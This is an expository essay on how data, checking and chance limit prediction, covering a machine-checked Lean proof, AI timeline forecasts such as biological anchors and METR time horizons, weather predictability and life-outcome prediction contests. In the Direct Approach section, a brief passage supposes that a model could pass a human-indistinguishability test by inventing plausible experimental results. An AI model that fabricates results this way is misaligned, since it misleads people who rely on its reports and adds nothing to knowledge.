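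Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checking program went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes tests in which that program checked the full proof in less than half an hour.

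The checkers can verify the proof without anyone understanding it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Rubinstein also checked a shortened version of the proof, which appeared on November 25 and has about 76,000 lines. The same theorem has proofs of very different lengths, so the length $n$ in LeCun's formula is not a fixed property of a problem.

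The proof shows that a system that includes a language model and a checker can produce an extremely long and entirely correct output. It doesn't show that Claude can write 17 million lines of Lean without error, because Claude presumably used the compiler to find and repair mistakes along the way. A month earlier, AI systems had also produced a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Neither result conflicts with Kalai and Vempala's bound, because a theorem's truth follows from axioms and isn't an arbitrary fact.

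### Where no checker exists

Most tasks have no automatic checker like Lean. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks tasks by the quality of the feedback they give a learner. Formal proofs are at the top, because a program can verify every output immediately. Writing ordinary software comes next, because a failed test reveals a fault but passing every test doesn't prove there are none. Tasks such as recognising images rank below software because they give only noisy feedback. Tasks in which the target shifts in response to the learner, as when people try to game a ranking algorithm, rank lower still, as do tasks in which no observation could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

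Even a formal proof depends on the formal statement meaning what people intend, which Lean can't verify. Experts had carefully examined Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. Someone who asks a model to write and prove a formal specification for new software usually has no statement that experts have already examined.

Without a formal checker, a person or another model can review the work. A reviewer who finds and corrects 90% of the errors lowers the error rate in LeCun's example from 0.001 to 0.0001. The chance that all 10,000 tokens are right then rises from 0.005% to about 37%, if the remaining errors are independent. But if the reviewer shares enough of the writer's misconceptions to miss half of the errors every time, that chance stays below 0.7% however many times the reviewer reads the text. Reviewers who use the same sources or the same underlying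 model as the writer are likely to share the writer's misconceptions.

LeCun's formula gives the chance of a flawless output, which is often the wrong measure. It in effect uses a loss function that treats a long report with one wrong date as no better than nonsense. Most readers would lose little from the wrong date, so their loss depends more on the number and seriousness of the errors. But a single error can ruin a dosage calculation or the code that controls a rocket. In such cases the accumulating-error argument still largely applies unless someone can check the result.

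## Forecasts of AI progress based on how much data learning needs

Forecasting AI requires estimating what it would take to build systems that don't exist yet. Sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs, seems a natural starting point because more examples require more computation, and the price of computation has fallen fairly steadily. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, based a long forecast on this idea. Later forecasters have mostly relied on measurements instead, first of a model's loss and then of the length of the tasks it can complete.

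### The biological anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as a guide to the size of the model. The central formula is

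$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second. $P$ is its number of parameters, $KP^\alpha$ is the number of training examples, and $H$ is the length of one example in subjective seconds. Cotra's central values were $10^{16}$ for $F$, ten times the estimate for a brain, and $3\times10^{14}$ for $P$. With $K$ = 1,700 and $\alpha$ = 0.8, the values in one of Cotra's worked examples, the model needs about $6\times10^{14}$ training examples. If each lasts one subjective second, training takes about $6\times10^{30}$ operations, tens of millions of times as many as GPT-3's training took.

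The exponent α came from learning theory and experiment. The classical √(d/n) guarantee stays the same if the data grow in proportion to the VC dimension, which itself grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This suggests an α of about 1. Experiments by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues suggested 0.74 for language models. Cotra used a wide range centred on 0.8.

Neither source measures how much data a transformative model needs. The classical guarantee is an upper bound, too loose to be informative about large networks. The experiments show how much text a model of a given size needs to avoid overfitting, not how much it needs to do a scientist's job. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, found some further theoretical support for α = 1 but also found that measured exponents varied widely between experiments.

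In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. Jacob Hilton estimated that this would delay Cotra's forecast by a few years, in a comment on a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones, raising the exponent α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the requirement by $100{,}000^{0.2}$, which is 10. Cotra's long-run trends, as summarised by Epoch AI, imply a similar delay. Spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every two to three. Together these multiply the effective computation available to a developer by about 2.5 a year, so a tenfold higher requirement takes about two and a half more years to meet.

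As nostalgebraist noted, the direction of this change is odd. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to reach any given loss with less compute, which should bring advanced AI closer. Cotra's date moved later because the formula fixes the number of parameters by analogy with the brain, and the finding implied that a model of that size should be trained on more data. A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a reason to doubt the analogy. An animal can double its data only by living about twice as long, so evolution may have favoured large brains that learn from little experience. A developer who can buy data more cheaply might get the same ability from a smaller model.

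### What counts as one example

The length of an example, $H$, matters much more than the exponent. Cotra explained the difficulty in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. For a language model, one example might be a single word. For a program that plays StarCraft, it might be a ten-minute game with a win or a loss at the end, and for an animal under natural selection it is a lifetime that does or doesn't produce offspring. Cotra called this length the effective horizon and considered values from one second to about 30 years. Epoch AI lists the resulting estimates:

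| Effective horizon | Median training operations | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |

The other 35% went to estimates based on a human childhood, the human genome and the whole of evolution, and to the possibility that every estimate was too low. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the difference between the first row and the last amounts to about 13 years.

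Multiplying by $H$ has some theoretical support. If a learner gets one score after 1,000 actions, the noise from the other 999 obscures the effect of any one of them. The variance of the learner's estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, and so does the number of attempts needed to average out the noise.

Cotra took long horizons seriously mainly because a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person at most language-based jobs. Cotra guessed that developers would have to train directly for the ability to learn, as evolution had done over generations that lasted months or years. For example, for a model that masters an unfamiliar video game in an hour, Cotra assumed 3 billion parameters, $10^{11}$ operations per second and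 one-hour training examples. The formula then gives about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train the model, or $200 million at Cotra's assumed price.

But even in a long task, a learner may need the final result for only a small part of what it learns. In another of Cotra's examples, a simulated body has to learn both how to walk and which way to go. Walking is complicated, but each movement gives immediate feedback. The right direction is a single fact that the learner discovers only after 10,000 steps. If 99% of what it has to learn gets immediate feedback and 1% gets feedback only after 10,000 steps, the average horizon is about 100 steps. If the delayed share is 0.1%, the average is about 11. People can also reward intermediate steps or have the model imitate experts. Epoch concluded that nobody can yet make this calculation for real tasks, so the formula is hard to use for quantitative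 forecasts even if it is correct.

### What later reviews found

Cotra's median date was about 2050, with a probability of roughly 8% before 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this now seems late because of an estimate unrelated to learning theory. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates are near 200%, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 4,000 over ten years. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent less time on this component than on any other.

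John Crox put recent measurements into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, and its forecast for transformative AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The change shows which input had the largest error, but it doesn't confirm the estimate of how much training transformative AI needs, because nobody has trained such a system. The new date matches only other people's current forecasts.

*A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), by Jennifer Lin, questions whether the methods of 2020 could produce such a model at any size. Of the four parts of a predictor's error, the formula $KP^\alpha$ covers the error from finite data. It has no term for the error that arises when a class of models contains no good rule, or when the training method can't find one. Lin thought it about 50% likely that the brain relies on some ingredient of this sort that the 2020 methods lack, while a commenter put the chance at 5% and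 Cotra's estimate at about 10%. Lin agreed that the dispute came from different priors, and argued in the discussion of the review that this one unknown may matter more than all the calculations.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If training one enormous model by known methods would work, the date when someone can afford it is a rough latest date for the AI being forecast, since researchers may find a cheaper way sooner. This use suits a formula derived from upper bounds, but it still depends on such training working, which Lin doubted.

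### Text that a judge can't tell from human writing

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to forecast AI progress without a comparison to the brain. Their Direct Approach (2023) starts from the scaling laws for language models and estimates how low the loss must fall before a model can stand in for a human writer. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), an earlier version, calls the measure "k-performance". A model has k-performance if a trained judge can't distinguish its output from a person's over a length of $k$ tokens. *Now this is forecasting* explains that the method is "direct" because it uses measured performance where Cotra used an analogy.

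The link between loss and length comes from the theory of statistical tests. Suppose the judge knows exactly how probable each token is for a human writer and for the model, and starts with even odds. Each token shifts the odds a little. If the model's loss exceeds the irreducible value by δ nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), the logarithm of the odds moves by δ per token on average. Strictly, this is the rate for text by a person, but the rate for the model's own text is similar when the two are close. The judge therefore reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about

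$$k = \frac{\ln 20}{\delta} \approx \frac{3}{\delta}$$

tokens. An excess of 0.01 gives 300 tokens, about the length of a page. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the excess is about 0.25 in the original scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and about 0.15 in the later refit. An ideal judge would need only about 12 or 20 tokens. Human judges extract less from each token, so Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for a slower judge. One who gets a tenth of the available evidence would need 3,000 tokens when δ is 0.01.

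Barnett and Besiroglu treat the resulting amount of computation as an upper bound. A system that could write research papers indistinguishable from a scientist's could presumably do much of the scientist's work. But it might be able to do that work before its papers became indistinguishable, because many of the differences a judge could detect have nothing to do with skill. Developers can also train a model further specifically for the task. Events so far fit this view. Astral Codex Ten reports that by early 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours. If training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the rate that review gives, the largest would have used around $2\times10^{26}$ operations. Under the refitted scaling law, an excess of 0.01 would require about $3\times10^{30}$, over ten thousand times as many.

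The bound is not a guarantee, however. When the judge reaches 20-to-1 odds, the total excess over the text is 3 nats, which leaves room for large differences in skill. Suppose a page contains one crucial step that people get right 90% of the time and the model only 10%. This difference uses up just

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.8$$

nats. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that the model's probability of success must be within √(total excess/2) of a person's. To ensure a difference of at most 10 percentage points over 300 tokens, δ would have to be about 0.00007 instead of 0.01, which would take more than a trillion times as much computation. A real model's errors probably don't all fall on the crucial step, but the loss alone can't exclude it.

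A related problem is that the judge in this test checks only whether a text is typical of scientists' papers, not whether the experiments it reports took place. A model could pass by inventing results with the right distribution, just as a calibrated model invents birthdays, and its papers would add nothing to knowledge.

The estimate also extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the data used to fit it. Under the original fit, reaching an excess of 0.01 takes between $10^{32}$ and $10^{33}$ operations, at least a hundred times the figure from the refit, although the two fits give nearly the same predictions for existing models. Besiroglu co-authored the refit, which came out a year after the Direct Approach.

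### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Forecasters can avoid these theoretical links by extrapolating AI's ability directly. Cotra rejected this in 2020 because nobody agreed on what to put on the vertical axis. "I think the y-axis will be hotly debated," Cotra told Filan. AI seemed centuries away when measured by the share of jobs automated, but only a few years away when measured by the list of senses it had mastered.

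In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, offered a possible axis for measuring AI progress. It measured how long various software and research tasks take people, and for each AI system found the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This "time horizon" had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and faster in the latest year. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that year by the AI Futures Project, used the trend to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The successor model, released at the end of 2025, relates the time horizon to computation and algorithmic progress instead of the date, but still extrapolates the trend.

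titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the equations. The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, $n$ doublings take

$$4.5\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

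months, which never exceeds 45. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after three years and nine months. The two main forecasters disagreed greatly about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs, but the choice of curve reduces the effect of that disagreement. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, and before any allowance for AI speeding up AI research, the times are:

| Required time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
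|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |

Even a system that started at 15 nanoseconds would reach ten years in under 45 months on the faster curve. titotal also found that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, and that one of their arguments for it counted against it. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to, but if so, the models improved more slowly than their release dates suggest.

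Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked titotal's draft for errors. He agreed to drop that argument and treated the 10% as uncertain in an updated version, but still disagreed about method. titotal concedes that the curve could be defended as an approximation for a short period, after which the forecasters switch to another method. That answers the complaint about infinity, but it doesn't explain why the curve should bend upwards at this particular rate.

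None of these calculations uses a bound from learning theory, which is mostly reasonable for forecasting a date. The classical upper bounds are too loose to predict when a system will succeed, and the minimax lower bounds concern worst cases that tasks like programming evidently don't resemble. Measured performance already reflects the combined effects of model class, data and computation.

Elementary statistics would still have helped to judge whether long tasks get easier. The forecasters suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, partly because tutorials and worked examples are much scarcer for long tasks. Feedback is scarcer too. If a developer can run attempts that add up to a million hours of human work, that allows 4 million attempts at 15-minute tasks, 4,000 at six-week tasks, but only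 50 at ten-year tasks. With 50 attempts, the margin of error on the success rate is about 14 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell whether a change had raised it from 50% to 55%. A model may still learn long tasks from feedback on shorter steps or by generalising from shorter tasks, so this isn't a limit on what AI can learn. But forecasters who predict accelerating progress should explain which of these will happen.

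Cotra's effective horizon is easily confused with METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a finished model can do. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of a horizon back to Cotra, who defined it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has improved a model. Astral Codex Ten treats the short-horizon estimate as refuted because AI can already do tasks that take seconds and isn't yet transformative. But models that complete hour-long tasks did most of their learning by predicting the next token, which gives feedback at every token. Their success suggests that models can learn to do long tasks from immediate feedback, which supports the lower of Cotra's estimates.

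### General relativity from three frames

Some writers on AI have made the opposite mistake of assuming that enough intelligence can replace nearly all data. In "That Alien Message" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, imagined a civilisation of very clever people who receive pictures from another universe and work out much of its physics from a few of them. He then claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might not prefer the theory to Newton's.

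Counting bits gives the claim some support. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one hypothesis from a million if each answer rules out half of those that remain. Three colour frames, each of a million pixels, contain 72 million bits in total, far more than it takes to write down a physical theory. People use only a tiny part of what they see, so a better reasoner could certainly learn more from the same pictures.

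In "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?" (2023), titotal concluded that it couldn't, because the frames in the example don't contain the necessary information. Bits help to choose between theories only where the theories predict different pictures. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres over three frames. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by less than one part in a billion, or at most about a tenth of the width of an atom over this fall. The learner would also have to estimate the strength of gravity from the same frames, and a slightly different estimate could account for even that difference. More frames of the same apple wouldn't help much, so this is close to an identification problem.

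Bayes' rule shows what is left for intelligence to do:

$$\frac{P(\text{relativity}\mid\text{frames})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{frames})} = \frac{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{relativity})}{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{rival})} \times \frac{P(\text{relativity})}{P(\text{rival})}.$$

If both theories predict the same frames, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the learner's odds don't change. A simpler rival to relativity might be that unsupported things accelerate downwards. If relativity takes 100 more bits to describe than this rival, and the learner halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, the odds against relativity are about $10^{30}$ to 1.

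Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that his claim was only about considering relativity. But a learner that ranks every possible theory by simplicity has relativity on its list before it sees anything, so on this reading the frames of the apple add nothing. A better reply is that the frames also show shadows, colours, blur and perhaps grass bending under its own weight, and the learner is looking for one simple theory that explains all of it. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry that relativity uses decades before physicists needed it, and Einstein arrived at the theory with few anomalies to explain. A mind that inferred the laws of light from the image might find that Einstein's theory was the simplest way to combine them with gravity.

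In titotal's defence, Einstein could draw on two centuries of experiments with electricity and light and observations of the planets. These had shown that light has the same speed for every observer, whereas a webcam picture of slow objects looks the same whether or not that is true. Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because no algorithm can find the shortest theory that explains a given picture. But the argument from counting bits fails, because most of the 72 million bits have no bearing on the choice between theories.

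A few observations can be enough when they are the right ones. In 1919, astronomers tested general relativity with a few photographs of stars near an eclipsed sun. They knew what to photograph because they already had the theory. Prior learning can also reduce the amount of new data needed. A present-day language model could mention general relativity after seeing one picture of an apple, because its training data covered the theory. Cotra made a similar point about children. A child's brain performs only about $10^{24}$ operations on the way to adulthood, by the estimate given to Filan. Cotra gave just 5% weight to the idea that AI could be trained with that few operations, because the way children learn had already evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

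## Predicting the weather and the course of people's lives

Researchers can calculate how much a few pictures of an apple reveal about gravity, because each theory specifies what the pictures should show. Nobody can do that calculation for next month's weather, or for the school grades a nine-year-old will have at fifteen, so researchers have had to estimate how well anyone could predict them. Learned systems have since tested some of these estimates.

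### Lorenz's argument for a two-week horizon

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) argued that some fluids obey exact laws, yet no observer can distinguish them from fluids that are partly random.

Chaos alone doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. If every error doubled in five days whatever its size, forecasters could gain five days by halving the error in their starting measurements, and five more by halving it again. Lorenz argued that errors in small features grow faster and spread to larger ones. A mistake about one cloud soon becomes a mistake about a thunderstorm, and days later about the pattern of highs and lows across a continent. Lutsko (2019) explains in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* that each doubling in scale takes much longer than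 the one before.

Suppose the last doubling, to the largest weather systems, takes a time τ. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, each earlier doubling takes about 0.63 times as long as the next one. An error that starts at an arbitrarily small scale then reaches the largest after

$$\tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau.$$

If τ is five days, the total is about 13.5 days. Perfect knowledge of every feature larger than 1/128 the size of the largest systems would give 13 days, so measuring everything smaller would add only half a day.

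This isn't a theorem about the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report, which extrapolated from a five-day error-doubling time in an early computer model. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with a pattern of turbulence that doesn't suit them. Durran and Gingrich (2014) simulated two winter storms and concluded that errors in large features may often limit forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest features. Later simulations have put the horizon between about 15 days and somewhat over 20.

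### Following the weather for a month

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting conditions would let a model follow the real weather for longer than that. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather six hours ahead and forecasts further by taking its own output as input. Starting from a standard reconstruction of the weather on a past date, they ran a two-day forecast, compared it with what had happened, and calculated how a small change in each starting value would alter the error. They adjusted the values to reduce the error, repeated this many times, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

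They fitted 14 days of weather for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they fitted 32 days using more precise arithmetic. These forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days by a common standard, and were detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days.

The adjustments used the very weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they can't find such starting conditions in real time, and present the result as proof that the conditions exist. But in a chaotic system, their existence may prove little. For example, one chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops any whole part. Suppose a number counts as heads if it is at least one half, and as tails otherwise. Each binary digit of the starting number then determines one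 flip, so for any 30 coin flips already made, some starting number reproduces all 30, but the rule still can't predict the 31st.

GraphCast has less freedom than this, because its roughly ten million starting values are only 1.6% as many as the numbers in a 32-day forecast. However, neighbouring numbers on a weather map are strongly related, so 1.6% may still allow plenty of freedom. Longer fits also needed finer and finer adjustments, as in the coin example.

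A fairer measure is how long the forecasts stayed ahead after the last observation used to fit them. The advantage lasted about 16 days with the 14-day fits, vanishing around day 30, but only about five days with the 32-day fits. Neither result clearly exceeds the traditional horizon for someone who has to forecast from past data. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average of all 732 corrections to every starting condition, so the correction wasn't tailored to each date's later weather. This reduced the error by only 1 to 2%.

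It is also unclear what the adjustments corrected. The same adjusted starting conditions reduced the four-day error by 21% in Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so some of the changes must have compensated for GraphCast's faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the original starting conditions and adjusted the network instead, again with hindsight, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. When they let both change, but accepted a new starting condition only if it also helped Pangu-Weather, the gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This method may give better estimates of the true starting state, but only in retrospect.

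### Models without the butterfly effect

Another objection is that AI weather models lack the process that Lorenz's argument depends on. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may not be a defect, because small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may have little influence on large-scale weather.

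Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Similarly, Pangu-Weather keeps useful skill for 9.3 days when it forecasts in 24-hour steps, but its one-hour version has faster-growing errors and keeps useful skill for only 2.0 days.

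A coarse model can evidently learn the average effect of small motions without inheriting their errors, which helps explain why these models forecast so well. But it also means that errors grow slowly in such a model partly because of its data, so their slow growth there is poor evidence that they grow slowly in the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, with useful skill for 6.5 days. Physical equations fail badly at this because friction and mixing destroy information about the past.

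### The record of AI forecasts

AI models have much more clearly refuted another estimate, that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of data. Current models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely resembled today and copy what followed, a method that suffers badly from the curse of dimensionality. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out, neural networks instead learn a smooth rule and can apply what they learn in one region to another. The estimate applied to one method, but people had treated it as a reason to doubt all methods.

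According to Mukunda's column *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, DeepMind's model outperformed almost every physics-based model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center during the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. Mukunda wrote in 2026 that several AI models now equal or beat the best physics-based ones at medium-range forecasts, which look up to about two weeks ahead, and that some weather services have begun to retire their older systems. All these forecasts fall within Lorenz's horizon.

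The models do worse on weather unlike anything in their records. Mukunda describes a 2025 experiment in which Hassanzadeh's group removed all hurricanes of Category 3 and above from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet. They then gave it the conditions that had preceded Category 5 storms, and it always predicted Category 2. Physical equations supply information the reduced records lacked, since they still hold at wind speeds nobody has measured. Weather that breaks only a local record is a less severe test, because a model may have learned from similar events elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 as an example.

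### The Fragile Families Challenge

No theory like Lorenz's exists for people's lives, and the best-known evidence about a limit on how well they can be predicted comes from a competition. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades and material hardship. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables about each child's first nine years and could train on the outcomes of 2,121 families.

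The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best scores were about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. The winners did only slightly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

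To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They deliberately included many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Some children's circumstances changed after the data ended. One girl's father died, and one boy began attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. In other cases the survey had missed something, such as an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school, or had measured something too coarsely. For example, a girl whose mother sometimes threw her out of the house had ticked "not very close", the lowest option.

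Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as irreducible error, since no algorithm could have recovered them from the survey. They add that 2,121 families are far too few to learn how thousands of variables combine. The interviews make both explanations plausible but can't establish how much of the error each accounts for. People who already know an outcome can usually find a cause for it, and many children lose a parent without their grades collapsing.

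Predictions were also poor across a much larger set of outcomes than those six. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. The models predicted height at 15 much better, with an R² of 0.62 and a gain of 0.29, but the researchers found that sex and height at age nine were enough to match that accuracy.

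### Population registers and language models

These studies used a few thousand families and mostly standard methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition with far more data. Its 147 participants predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, some from a survey and some from government registers covering the whole population. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

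| Data and method | People with known outcomes in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, best model (decision trees) | about 4 million | 0.59 |
| Registers, transformer trained on life histories | about 4 million | 0.57 |
| Registers, fine-tuned language model | about 4 million | 0.57 |
| Survey, best model (decision trees) | 987 | 0.76 |
| Survey, stated intention to have children only | 987 | 0.64 |

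The survey had an advantage because more of its members had children, 22% against 15%. After the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, but it still had the smaller error when they tested both models on the same people. Asking people whether they planned to have a child improved predictions more than millions of additional records did. Combining the two sources raised F1 slightly, from 0.63 to 0.68, on the cases where both were available.

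Sivak and colleagues also note that the best models scored three times as high as a baseline using age, education and a few other demographic facts. That comparison exaggerates how well the models did, because the baseline predicted a birth only when the estimated probability exceeded one half. The baseline scored 0.19 on the registers, while predicting that everyone would have a child would have scored 0.26.

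Language models have done better on a different task. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans, written out as text. Given part of a history, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. This is a real improvement, especially in timing, but some of these events follow from earlier ones almost by rule, as the end of military service follows its start. The result doesn't show that a similar model could predict a teenager's grades six years ahead.

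### Ways to estimate a ceiling

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any life outcome unpredictable. They argue that limits depend on the information used, and that nobody can know that all reducible error has been eliminated. They are right that low scores can't establish a ceiling on accuracy, but a researcher who specifies the inputs and makes some assumptions can estimate one without a perfect model.

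One way to estimate the ceiling on prediction is to measure the same outcome twice. If the two measurements have independent errors and a correlation of 0.8, 20% of the variance in each is measurement error. No predictor can have an R² above 0.8 unless its inputs carry information about those errors. The true ceiling may be much lower, because this method captures only measurement error and not unpredictable events such as a death in the family.

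Another is to compare cases with identical inputs. Half the average squared difference between the outcomes of two such cases equals the irreducible squared error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1-Y_2)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)\big].$$

If pairs of children with the same records had grades that differed by one point, the irreducible squared error would be 0.5. But with 12,942 variables, no two children have the same records. Researchers can use near matches, but then some of the difference in the children's grades comes from differences in their records, so the estimate of the irreducible error tends to be too high. Lorenz tried the same approach with weather, searching old records for days that resembled each other, and also found too few close matches.

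Simulation doesn't require matches if the source of the randomness is well understood. Sivak and colleagues simulated people with known ages, partners and intentions, and randomly determined when each couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the chance events reached an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 for a population like the survey's, and between 0.88 and 0.96 for one like the registers'. Each range reflects different assumptions about how many births result from failed contraception. The competition's best scores, 0.76 and 0.59, were well below these figures, so luck in conception and pregnancy can't account for the whole gap between those scores and a perfect 1.

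This ceiling could be too high or too low. The simulation leaves out chance in jobs and relationships, and including it would lower the ceiling. The simulation also treats differences in fertility between couples as luck, but medical tests could reveal some of them, which would raise the ceiling. Many of the children born in the first eight months of 2021 had already been conceived when the data ended. Health records might have shown these pregnancies, but the organisers had withheld records of treatments and prescriptions as too sensitive.

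### Why a plateau is weak evidence

In the Dutch competition, the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues take such agreement as a sign that better algorithms would not have helped much, but the models could also have all missed the same predictable pattern. Suppose an outcome depended entirely on whether a child's family had answered "yes" to an odd number of ten particular questions, with every pattern of answers equally common. No single answer would correlate with the outcome. Cantrell and colleagues' procedure keeps at most 50 variables, selected by their individual correlations, so it would keep these ten only by chance. Thousands of models would then have an R² near zero, even though someone who knew the rule could predict every outcome correctly. Real lives are unlikely to follow such a rule, but subtler combinations could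 be missed in the same way.

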